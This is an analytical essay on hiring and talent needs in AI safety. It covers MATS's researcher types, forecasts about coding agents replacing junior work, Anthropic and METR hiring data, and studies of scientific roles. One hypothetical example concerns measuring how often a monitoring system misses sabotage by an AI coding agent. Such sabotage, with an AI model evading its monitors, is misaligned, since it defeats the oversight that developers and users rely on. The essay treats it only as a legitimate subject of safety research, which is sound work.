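| Amplifiers become the most wanted type | Between January 2027 and January 2028 | AI takes over technical tasks faster than management, and research still needs teams of people |
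| Labs want a Connector and Iterator in one person | Within "a few years" | AI replaces most of an Iterator's experimental skill, but people still have to choose and judge the experiments |
| Employers need fewer juniors for technical execution | Between late 2027 and late 2030 | AI does well-defined tasks reliably enough for a few experienced people to supervise it |

The first two forecasts can both come true, because a type can become more valuable without becoming the one employers most want. An organization might pay more for an excellent Connector but still hire only one. The evidence for the Connector forecast is thin. MATS gave no count, and the 23 interviews included funders and governance organizations, so "a majority" of the technical ones may mean fewer than ten.

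Kidd reasoned that tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would reduce the technical skill people need to contribute to research, so management, networking and other people skills would become scarcer than technical ability. He said this rested on his own predictions about AI progress, and that "jaggedness" could slow the change. Jaggedness means AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. If an agent writes good code but often misreads its results, a team still needs people with enough technical skill to notice.

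Just before making the prediction, Kidd said that Iterators would account for most future hiring needs, which seems to conflict with it. He may have meant that most hires would still be Iterators even when Amplifiers were harder to find, but he didn't explain.

He also discussed the plan to build an AI system that can speed up alignment research under human direction. He said this plan will work only if the field has plenty of research directions for AI assistants to pursue. That is a reason to want more Connectors. Teichman reported a similar suggestion, apparently from an interviewee in the second study, that new agendas combined with automated research could speed up progress in AI safety.

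Teichman's account changes the types least. He said that labs still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills in a few years. Labs that could not find someone who was both a Connector and an Iterator wanted "at a minimum Iterators with extreme research taste". Such a person is still an Iterator by MATS's definition. On this view, Iterators could stay at the top of the ranking even as most current Iterators became harder to place.

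None of these forecasts has a useful track record. When the reader asked how far to trust them, Teichman replied that, if the past was any guide, they were "directionally correct, but subject to change". But according to the first MATS report, the 2024 interviewees did not consistently agree about future needs, so they left no shared forecast to check now. Teichman suggested looking again in two years.

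### Senior and junior engineers with coding agents

Employers in the late-2025 interviews thought that AI helped experienced people most. MATS reported that senior engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively than juniors did. Seniors noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code uncritically and built tangled "spaghetti code" that somebody had to rewrite.

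This was one reason employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more.

The interviewees were mostly team leaders and founders, so this is largely senior people's view of junior work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) partly tests that view, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests.

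Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison controlled for the type of task, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions.

Knowledge of the task clearly helped, but most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. A junior researcher who understands a problem reasonably well might therefore get nearly as much from an agent as an expert does. The result does not refute the employers, because the study measured knowledge of the task rather than seniority. A senior engineer using an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Badly structured code can also pass all its tests and cause trouble months later, when somebody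 tries to change it.

The same study offers tentative support for Kidd's forecast. In sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggested that skill in managing people might carry over to directing an agent, but noted that managers may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which the study counted as evidence of success.

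Seniors may soon lose their advantage in spotting bad code. According to an article by The Decoder, Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and expected it to be strictly better within the year. Once code rarely needs correcting, asking for the right thing matters more. Users in the Claude Code study still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it.

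Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that young researchers were often especially good with the newest tools because they had used them constantly. Some companies had begun to let applicants use AI in coding interviews, and he thought timed programming puzzles might be on their way out. If so, speed on a CodeSignal test taken without AI, which MATS once treated as a sign of a strong Iterator, will be a weaker guide to how someone will do the job.

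It is less clear how beginners will develop research taste, which Kidd thought came mainly from practice. An agent that runs tests in an hour instead of a week could give a beginner far more practice, but a beginner who also lets the agent form the hypotheses and interpret the results gets almost none.

### What changed at Anthropic

Most of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that they transform work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's employees usually progress. They begin with tasks that someone else specifies, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they get a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. This is close to the path from a beginning Iterator to an experienced one, and then to someone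 who sets agendas.

Claude has progressed furthest on the early part of that path. As of May 2026, it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that by September, Anthropic was saying Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That is a large share for a role the forecasts mostly reserved for people.

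Research has sped up much less than these numbers might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. At less than twice the speed, the project in the earlier example would take more than 50 hours. If choosing and checking still took 20 of those hours, they would make up less than 40% of the total rather than 71%.

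Another possibility is that experiments became much shorter while checking and coordinating took longer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

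Nobody could check all this work by reading it. At 250 words a minute, engineers and researchers would each need 424 hours to read what their agents wrote in a week, as Hochstein noted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), and a week has only 168 hours. They therefore have to decide which outputs deserve their attention and which they can leave to another agent, which takes research judgment as well as good organization.

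Anthropic's hiring had also changed. Juniors made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 but only 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation. Hochstein's explanation was that managers now think agents can do the well-defined tasks juniors usually carry out. Hochstein also worried that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

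The number of juniors can grow even as their share falls. Anthropic tripled in size over the year, according to a Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. If its technical staff had grown from 100 to 300 while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. But other evidence suggests that demand did drop. Advertised junior posts fell sharply after December 2025, and in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

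At Anthropic, then, demand for junior technical work began to fall well before employers had forecast. But the study covered the whole company, most of which does not do safety research, and one company that uses AI unusually heavily can't show when other employers will follow. Anthropic was also close to listing its shares at the time, and outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

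The evidence on Amplifiers is mixed. Managing agents took up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%, and technical staff who managed nobody spent 16% more time in meetings than a year before. There was clearly more coordination to do, but engineers were doing much of it themselves, so a team might meet this need by hiring engineers who are good at directing agents, without adding a manager.

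Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. This is a reason to expect less demand for managers. Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

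By yams's rule of one manager for every 5 to 10 Iterators, a project with 50 Iterators needs 5 to 10 managers. If agents let 10 Iterators do the same work, the project needs only one or two, so automating Iterators' work also reduces the need for people to manage them. Kidd's forecast can still come true if organizations use the savings to start more projects, or if employers count managing agents as an Amplifier's skill.

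### Hiring people to set the agenda

Anthropic accepted applications until November 22, 2026 for a residency aimed at established technical leaders. It wanted professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers, and it did not require a background in machine learning. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic reasoned that as models improve, setting an agenda and judging which work deserves the effort become the most important human skills.

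That sounds like demand for Connectors, but the first MATS report called it nearly impossible to hire them from outside AI safety. Anthropic thinks senior people in other quantitative fields often already have the necessary judgment and can learn enough about frontier AI during the residency. The first residents will be a good test of this.

However, residents will work with an Anthropic mentor on problems that the company's researchers have outlined. The mentors may include Hubinger, whom MATS classed as a Connector, and Perez, its central example of an Iterator. A resident therefore needs the judgment to frame a research agenda but will begin by working within someone else's. Such a resident is closer to the mixture of Connector and Iterator that Teichman described than to a Connector who arrives with a new theory and wants staff to pursue it.

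MATS has made more explicit room for new agendas. Its own residency has a track called Incubation for researchers who are founding a new AI safety agenda or an organization to pursue one. MATS says the track is not for people who want to join or extend an existing agenda, which excludes most of what an Iterator does. The first residents from the current application round start in early 2027. The residency is small compared with the fellowships, so MATS has added a route for Connectors while keeping its emphasis on Iterators.

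These programs will keep their value only if people remain better than AI at deciding what to study, and Anthropic is trying to make AI better at related kinds of judgment. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month post for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows use Claude to work on open problems in their fields and build tests and training environments for questions that have no single checkable answer. The post creates demand for conceptual thinkers now, but the work could reduce that demand if it succeeds.

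In the earlier example, AI cut the experiments to 8 hours, but choosing the question still took 10. If AI also cut that to one hour, the project would take 19 hours, including 10 for checking and coordinating. The advantage would then move from people who choose good questions to people who can tell whether the answers are right and get a team to act on them.

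## Seniority and the jobs that fit none of the three types

Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, which people of all three types can have or lack. Other AI safety employers similarly say they are short of people who can work without much supervision, whether in setting agendas, running experiments or managing. Much of the evidence for describing needs this way, rather than by type, comes from MATS's own second study.

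### Why employers hire so selectively

The second study traced selective hiring to a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. According to MATS, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops. An organization may therefore have money for another junior but nobody with time to train them, so it hires only people who need little guidance, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute right away.

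A new hire who turns out to need a lot of help takes time from the same few supervisors. Employers therefore rely on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. They learn more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

Suppose an organization has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and all 12 places are full. Hiring someone who works well alone but doesn't supervise adds one researcher and no room for juniors, while hiring someone who can also supervise adds three places as well. Employers who look only for independence can therefore get their work done without easing the shortage. At three juniors per supervisor, the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 would need about 670 to 830 supervisors with no other juniors.

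MATS's explanation is plausible, but selective hiring doesn't prove it. An employer with hundreds of applicants would probably pick the most independent ones even if its senior staff had plenty of time. MATS also found that some larger organizations clearly had the capacity to grow but were prevented by internal limits on headcount, which more supervisors would not fix. MATS argues that employers need fellowships because mentors can observe people there for months, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

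Some employers wanted to assess candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, while others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people. If three months is often too short to show who can work independently, four weeks is unlikely to be enough, though it could still show whether someone works well in a particular organization.

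In the evaluations that employers wanted, mentors could rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Of the three suggestions, this would probably take the least work, because the mentors have already spent months with the fellows.

### BlueDot's profiles

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks from AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is undated, but it had probably appeared by spring 2026, when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cited BlueDot research on the same subject.

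BlueDot combined their answers into illustrative profiles, organized by job.

| Job | Track record | What the person can do without much help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer or engineering lead | High-quality code written in a demanding company | Turn vague requirements into a working system; get a junior colleague past a difficult bug |
| Research lead | Publications and a reputation as an expert | Take a study from the first question to publication |
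| Communications lead | Good content for specific audiences | Manage large budgets and timelines |
| Policy lead | Direct work with government | Turn technical research into clear memos and get them to the right people |

BlueDot's ideal research lead asks questions that open up new directions, chooses the methods and organizes the work, so the role combines traits of a Connector, an Iterator and an Amplifier.

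Most of the profiles describe leads, so BlueDot's choice of jobs explains some of the emphasis on independence. It doesn't explain all of it, because employers also wanted engineers who led no team to cope with vague requirements. BlueDot spoke to few people for such a wide range of work. It also had a reason to present a lack of AI safety background as the main obstacle, because its article ends by recommending its own free course to applicants without that background.

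Independence doesn't necessarily take a long career. The managers who spoke to BlueDot accepted a few impressive projects in place of years of experience, and did not expect people to have spent years in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarized answers from 38 leaders of organizations in the field. Several of them thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be ready for a job. One to three years of policy experience also seemed to be plenty.

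But 80,000 Hours excluded technical research from this advice, and that is where MATS found the shortage of supervisors, so the two studies mostly describe different jobs. 80,000 Hours was also writing for job hunters and wanted to encourage them.

### One vacancy, two descriptions

A hypothetical nonprofit with 12 staff wants to know how often its monitoring system misses sabotage by an AI coding agent. The founder has already set the agenda and needs someone to run the project. MATS would call this a job for an Iterator. BlueDot would say the founder needs a researcher who can turn a vague question into a finished study.

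Two people apply. Ana has just completed a fellowship and runs experiments very quickly, but she needs about five hours of guidance a week. Ben is slower and needs one hour. Both are Iterators, and Ana does better under the rules that yams and colleagues proposed for spotting a strong Iterator, because they emphasize speed. But the founder has only ten hours a week for supervision, and the current researchers already use eight of them, so Ben gets the job.

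Knowing that the job was for an Iterator would have helped Ana decide whether to apply. She would be running experiments on someone else's agenda, so she would not need her own theory of AI risk or a record as a manager. But she still would not have known why she lost to a slower researcher. If she knew that the founder had only two hours to spare, she could look for an employer with more time, or finish a project with less help and apply again. "Become more independent" is poor advice by itself, because she could spend a year organizing conferences without supervision and be no better at testing monitoring systems.

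A training program could also respond differently to the two descriptions, by teaching experimental design and machine-learning engineering if employers want Iterators, or by changing how it supervises if they want independence. For example, a mentor might choose the experiments in the first month, let the fellow choose them in the third, and record how much help the fellow needed. That record would be more useful to this founder than a high score on a programming test.

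How much independence a job demands also depends on the employer's circumstances. If one of the current researchers left and freed three hours a week, the founder could hire Ana, even though the work would be the same.

### Governance jobs

yams and colleagues left governance organizations out of the 2024 ranking, but the second study included them. In a comment on the second MATS report, Teichman said that many governance jobs broadly fit the Amplifier type but were really "more nuanced". Some employers wanted people who could take a high-level idea and get it carried out in government. That requires technical knowledge, good judgment about organizations and a talent for explaining things to people without a technical background.

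Amplifiers are mainly managers, whereas a policy adviser may manage nobody and needs knowledge that an excellent research manager might not have. For example, an adviser who wants a law requiring outside tests of AI models has to know which committee will handle the bill, which agency could run the tests, and which supporters the bill would lose if it covered small companies.

Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They valued people who could work with opponents, accept partial victories and keep going through frustrating procedures. Because people learn much of this only by doing it, employers recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies. They considered that far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation.

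Some job requirements are unrelated to type or experience. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Fellowships can help fill jobs that require EU citizenship by teaching EU citizens about AI, but they can't make anyone else eligible.

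Not all governance jobs resemble an Amplifier's, either. The same review cited a 2023 post suggesting that think tanks, nonprofits and labs needed researchers who could develop valuable agendas, which sounds more like demand for Connectors. Newer, unpublished evidence pointed to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. If MATS treated governance as a branch of Amplifier work, it could easily overlook researchers who can develop agendas.

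The evidence on governance roles is much weaker than for technical research. The review found "close to zero" public information about what governance organizations currently need. It counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and puts their combined output, as a guess, at several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

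### Information security

Information security specialists protect computers and data from theft and tampering. AI labs need them partly to keep their models from being stolen. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that nearly half of the lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. The figure probably comes from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which analyzed postings from March 2023 to March 2026.

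That share shows substantial demand, but it doesn't measure scarcity. The analysis covered jobs in AI safety and security together, so it was bound to include many security jobs, some of which may be easy to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* provided better evidence of a gap in spring 2026, when it found very few programs training people for this work. The M3 fellowship for senior security professionals is a more recent attempt to fill that gap.

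The review leaves open how demand for security specialists will develop, given the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such a model can do some of their work, but attackers with similar models would give them more to do.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of frontier AI models, advertised a job that fits none of the three types. Its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* would need at least seven years of relevant experience to build the barriers that contain AI agents during tests and to fix weaknesses in METR's systems. The engineer would not set a research agenda, run experiments or manage a team. A fast experimenter may know nothing about securing a cloud server, so the Iterator label, which yams applied to research engineering, isn't enough to describe the job. Asking for a "senior person who works independently" isn't enough either, because a researcher with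 20 years' experience might be just as unqualified.

### METR's shortage of people

In August 2026, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that the organization could raise the money it needed but that the supply of talent limited its growth. METR had 35 staff, and Barnes ideally wanted a team several times larger. Business Insider reported her remarks, and 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarized them in Chinese, under a headline about being unable to hire even at $500,000 a year.

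Barnes did not say which kind of person was missing, but METR's job advertisements suggest an answer. In March 2026, METR merged its applications for research jobs into one. For *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asked for a combination of research science, research execution and software engineering, though it did not expect every applicant to have all three. Research leads also needed management skills, which METR defined to include setting a team's agenda. This definition combines work that MATS had divided between Connectors and Amplifiers.

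METR's alignment team planned to hire a lead first and other researchers later. This fits MATS's account of the supervision shortage, since new researchers need somebody to direct them.

By June, METR (2026) was mainly hiring people to run and improve its evaluations, at $285,548 to $503,116 a year. The top of that range matches the salary in the headline. The range was 12% to 14% higher than the $250,000 to $450,000 advertised in March, although the work had also changed. METR now wanted execution and software engineering much more than research science. A later version of the advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, required strong engineering, speed and attention to detail, but listed research taste only as "nice to have".

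This is close to an Iterator's job and suits an Iterator whose taste is still developing. Teichman had found that labs wanted Iterators with extreme research taste, but METR would pay up to half a million dollars for excellent execution without that taste, even as AI took over more of that kind of work.

Pay also varied by specialty. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in digital forensics, which involves reconstructing what happened in a security incident. Its minimum salary was about 41% above the minimum for running evaluations. METR therefore seems to be short of highly capable people in several specialties, and no single type covers them.

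METR relies less on references than the employers MATS described do. It said in March that it judged research applicants mainly through work tests. METR's *Careers* lists a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a trial of about two days as possible stages, and METR pays for the tests and trials. An unknown applicant can prove a lot this way, but a two-day trial can't show how they would handle six months of research with little guidance.

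Money may still be part of the problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay was similar to that at AI companies but didn't include stock. He thought clear regulation might persuade more of those companies' employees to join, so some of the people METR needs probably exist but work elsewhere. A few weeks later, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. The move helps METR but doesn't increase the number of experienced researchers in the field.

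### What a training program can do with each description

The three types are more useful than seniority for deciding what a program should teach. A program can give an Iterator experiments to run, a Connector experts to argue with and an Amplifier a project to manage. If employers say only that they want senior people, a program can recruit from other fields or wait for its alumni to gain experience, but it has little idea what to put in the curriculum.

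Whether someone can work independently also depends on the work. A senior engineer who has run large software projects alone may need constant help in a congressional office. A program that wants to produce independent people therefore first has to decide what work they should be able to do on their own.

MATS itself recommended particular kinds of work, such as practice in large codebases and placements in government. It also suggested teaching researchers about forecasting, the economics of computing power, and how different research agendas relate to different threats. Knowing these subjects would help people make decisions without asking a supervisor, but each is a specific, teachable subject.

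The types are less useful for jobs they don't cover. A program that knows only that it wants more Amplifiers can't tell whether to teach people to run team meetings or draft amendments. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposed that employers agree on names for common jobs and the skills each requires. A program could then teach those skills, and its mentors could report how well each fellow used them without help. Employers would also have to keep the lists up to date, since METR's main need in research hiring changed within about three months.

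## Whether researchers sort into distinct types

MATS's types describe people as well as work, because MATS attaches them to named researchers and uses them to decide whom to select. That is a stronger claim than a list of jobs and skills, which only has to describe the work. An organization can need agenda-setters, experimenters and managers even if most researchers could learn to do all of these jobs.

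### Four tests

A typology is a sound basis for selecting or advising people if it passes four tests:

- Judges who know a researcher's work, and who don't consult each other, choose the same type.
- Researchers cluster around the types instead of spreading evenly between them. Height fails this test, because most people are neither tall nor short.
- People keep their type for long enough that a program or an employer can plan around it.
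- A researcher's type predicts how well they will do a job better than a plain list of their skills does.

Agreement between judges is easy to overstate when one type is common. Suppose two judges each call 60% of researchers Iterators, 20% Connectors and 20% Amplifiers. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree about 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, judges who agree on 72% of researchers have a kappa of (0.72 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.5.

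### What MATS has tested

MATS attempted none of these tests in either report. The types began as a summary of what employers said they needed, and nobody sorted a sample of researchers into them. Teichman later said the types seemed "pretty solid", but this was only an impression.

MATS has since collected data that could be used to test whether researchers sort into types. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines whether these scores capture separate qualities or one overall impression. If a single factor explains most of the variation, mentors mostly see fellows as better or worse, which leaves little room for types. If the scores vary independently, types are possible but unproven, because fellows could differ on all four qualities without forming clusters.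 Neither result would reveal much about Amplifiers, since none of the scores covers managing people.

Two related MATS analyses are about prediction. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three earlier cohorts, and *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the summer 2026 cohort, which drew about 2,200 applicants. Those applicants chose research tracks, such as Empirical, Theory and Compute Infrastructure, rather than types. MATS does not seem to have published any comparison of how well types and skills predict performance.

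MATS listed the skills it looked for before it sorted researchers into types. In its account of the summer 2023 program, MATS said it selected and developed people mainly for depth (mastery of a specialist field), breadth (familiarity with many research agendas and tools) and taste.

Such a list can include information that a type omits. If mentors rate one Iterator's research taste at 4 out of 10 and another's at 9, both get the same label, but a lab that wants extreme taste should hire only the second. To make up for this, the label would have to convey something missing from the list, such as whether a person enjoys managing.

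### Researchers who cross the boundaries

The 2024 report named eight researchers as examples, four Connectors and four Iterators. According to a footnote, yams and colleagues left out many influential people whose careers did not obviously fit one type. Leaving them out is reasonable when choosing examples, but it makes the types look more distinct than they may be.

Kidd has since described two of the eight as crossing the boundaries between types. He told Haimes that Alex Turner, whom MATS had listed as a Connector, was great at the work of both a Connector and an Iterator. On The Cognitive Revolution, he named Dan Hendrycks as an example of an Iterator but added that he "maybe crosses some boundaries there". Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, but MATS had picked them as clear examples of their types.

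The definitions also leave room for disagreement. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had read the 2024 report and watched one of Kidd's talks. He still described the Iterator's core skills as essentially those of a machine-learning engineer, and Kidd had to add that Iterators were scientists too. Haimes had thought research leads were Amplifiers. This is weak evidence because both hosts were paraphrasing definitions rather than classifying people, but judges in a proper test would probably need more precise instructions.

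Kidd's own career shows how hard it is to judge whether a person's type is stable. He went from Iterator, as a physics PhD student, to Amplifier, which could be a change of type. But he also told Haimes that before joining MATS he had run a university effective altruism group for three or four years and held leadership positions in the scouts, so he may have been an Amplifier all along, working in an Iterator's job. MATS offers no rule for distinguishing a person's type from their current work.

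His advice assumes that people can change type. On The Cognitive Revolution, he warned Iterators that they would be "left in the lurch" if they did not build their management skills. How much such changes matter depends on how the types are used. If people typically keep a type for two years, MATS can use it to match a fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks, but not to forecast how many Connectors the field will have in 2032.

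yams and colleagues thought that researchers' abilities converge with experience. If so, the types are most distinct among beginners, the people a fellowship mostly selects. Unfortunately, beginners have also produced the least work for anyone to judge.

### Archetypes in biomedical research

Researchers who study science have tried to find types of researcher in data. *Task specialization across research careers* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2020) used the statements in which authors declare who did what on a paper. The study started with 70,694 medical and life-science papers by 347,136 authors, all from the PLOS journals. The statements covered five tasks: writing the paper, designing the experiments, performing them, analyzing the data, and contributing materials or tools.

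Most papers at the time had no such statements, so the team trained a statistical model to predict an author's tasks from seven facts, including their position in the author list, the number of authors and the years since their first publication. The team then used the model to estimate what 222,925 of these authors had done on more than 6.2 million papers. Finally, it divided each career into stages, took each person's median estimate for every task, and looked for archetypes within each stage.

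Three archetypes emerged. Leaders do most kinds of work except experiments, and are especially likely to design studies and write papers. Specialized scientists mostly perform experiments and analyze data. Supporting scientists score fairly low on every task. The table shows the percentage of each group who reached the next career stage.

| Career stage, by years since first publication | Leader | Specialized | Supporting |
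|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (under 5) | Not found | 93% | 83% |
| Early-career (5 to 14) | 84% | 30% | 16% |
| Mid-career (15 to 29) | 37% | 1% | 2% |
| Late-career (30 or more) | Final stage | Not found | Final stage |

The data ended in 2017, so only people who first published by 1987 could have reached the last stage, which means these figures are not simple dropout rates. Movement between archetypes was common. Of the scientists who reached the last stage, 67% had been Leaders in both middle stages, but 66% ended up as Supporting. The team suggested this was because many senior scientists let younger colleagues take the lead.

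The study uses the word "archetype", as MATS does, but it does not show that scientists form distinct groups. Archetypal analysis identifies extreme profiles and describes each person as a mixture of them. With three archetypes, the result can be pictured as a triangle with a pure type at each corner and everyone else inside. The method finds corners whether people cluster near them or spread evenly across the middle.

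Robinson-Garcia and colleagues then gave each scientist the label with the largest weight. Someone who was 45% Leader, 40% Specialized and 15% Supporting would count as a Leader, just like someone who was 90% Leader. A small shift in the first person's work could change their label, so some of the moves between archetypes may reflect only slight changes.

In tests on PLOS papers, the model got only 6% to 8% of tasks wrong on average. But it makes the same prediction for any two authors with the same seven facts, so it can't detect a senior scientist who unusually still does all the experiments. Years since first publication was also one of the inputs, so some of the change between career stages comes from an average that the model applied to everybody.

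The results apply only loosely to AI safety. The study covered only scientists with at least five publications, and its career stages span decades. Kidd said in January 2026 that the median MATS fellow was 27, so most fellows would presumably count as juniors, for whom the study found no Leader archetype. The study could not have found an Amplifier at any career stage, because its five tasks did not include managing people or projects. Its Leaders also differ from Connectors because they do much of the analysis too.

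### How the method and the team shape a role

*Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (2019), which also analyzes PLOS contribution statements, instead divides authors into specialists, versatiles and team-players. Its specialists contribute materials and tools much more often than expected and perform experiments much less. In the 2020 study, Specialized scientists are the ones who perform the experiments. The similar names therefore describe nearly opposite groups, which suggests that the types depend heavily on how researchers look for them.

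Roles also depend on team size. *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) summarizes earlier work by Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler, who found that larger teams divide their labor more, with each author doing fewer kinds of work. A MATS fellow with their own project may have to design the study, run it and write it up. After joining a large team at a frontier lab, the same person might only run experiments and look much more like a pure Iterator without having changed.

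*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) covers 730,914 papers, many of them in computer science, a field closer to AI safety. It identifies who wrote what from the personal shortcuts that authors define in LaTeX, a typesetting system. First authors, who are often junior, concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors, who are often the senior advisers, concentrated on introductions and discussions.

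This resembles the difference between an Iterator and a Connector. An author who wrote one technical section was also more likely to have written another. But Yang and colleagues grouped sections of papers, not people. The same researcher might write the methods section as a student and the introduction as a professor, so the pattern fits a career path at least as well as two kinds of person. The method also identified only 69% of those who said they had contributed to the writing.

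New tools may change roles too. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE from 2018 to 2025 and sorted contributions into six areas, from ideas to coordination. The number of areas each author took part in had been growing, but this trend reversed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2025 the average author covered 0.08 fewer areas than in 2022, a small drop from about 3.2. The drop came almost entirely from newly formed teams. Teams whose members had all published together before showed no clear change.

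ChatGPT reached every field at once, so Bianchini and Coroama had no unaffected group for comparison and could not prove that it was the cause. Contribution statements also record only whether someone took part in a task, not how much they did. Their explanation, which is still relevant to MATS, is that AI lets each researcher do more kinds of work alone, so a team needs fewer people on each task. Researchers could then specialize more in practice even as they become capable of a wider range of tasks. An employer who infers a person's type from their past tasks would miss that wider range.

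None of these studies tests MATS's types directly. They give good reason to think that scientific work divides into recognizable roles, but much less reason to think that each researcher fits one of them.

### What labels are good for

A typology can fail all four tests and still be convenient shorthand. "We need an Amplifier" is quicker to say than "we need someone who can manage researchers and follow their work", as long as both people mean the same thing by it. The name also makes managers harder to overlook in a field that gives researchers more status. Kidd told Haimes that he had been trying to interest 80,000 Hours in the Amplifier archetype. The label may have helped, though he could have described the shortage of managers without it.

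Some readers act on the types. After reading the 2024 report, the commenter Jamie put more weight on finding and supporting Iterators relative to Connectors. yams replied that the report described current needs and that teenagers would enter the job market later. Jamie already knew this, but other people who advise students may not.

People also apply the labels to themselves. Haimes told Kidd that he saw himself as an Amplifier, a judgment he could base on his experience running his own project. But a student who decides they are an Iterator after one successful experiment might stop reading theory or turn down a chance to manage a project. This is conjecture, as there is no evidence that MATS's labels have narrowed anyone's career.

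The biomedical data suggest that committing so early would be a mistake. Of the scientists who reached the last career stage, 98% had been Specialized as juniors, but 87% of all junior men and 84% of all junior women were Specialized too. Because nearly everyone started in the same role, knowing that role was little help in predicting where they would end up.

A label may also reflect the work people were given. At the early-career stage, 43% of men but only 27% of women were Leaders, which Robinson-Garcia and colleagues took as a sign of bias in who gets to lead. If AI safety employers hand out work unevenly, a typology based on people's past work would make that unevenness look like a difference in talent. That this happens in AI safety is also conjecture.

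There is better evidence that selectors favor the type easiest to measure. MATS gave ease of identification as one reason for favoring Iterators. Amplifiers are harder to screen for because their backgrounds vary so much that yams and colleagues struggled to specify what to look for.

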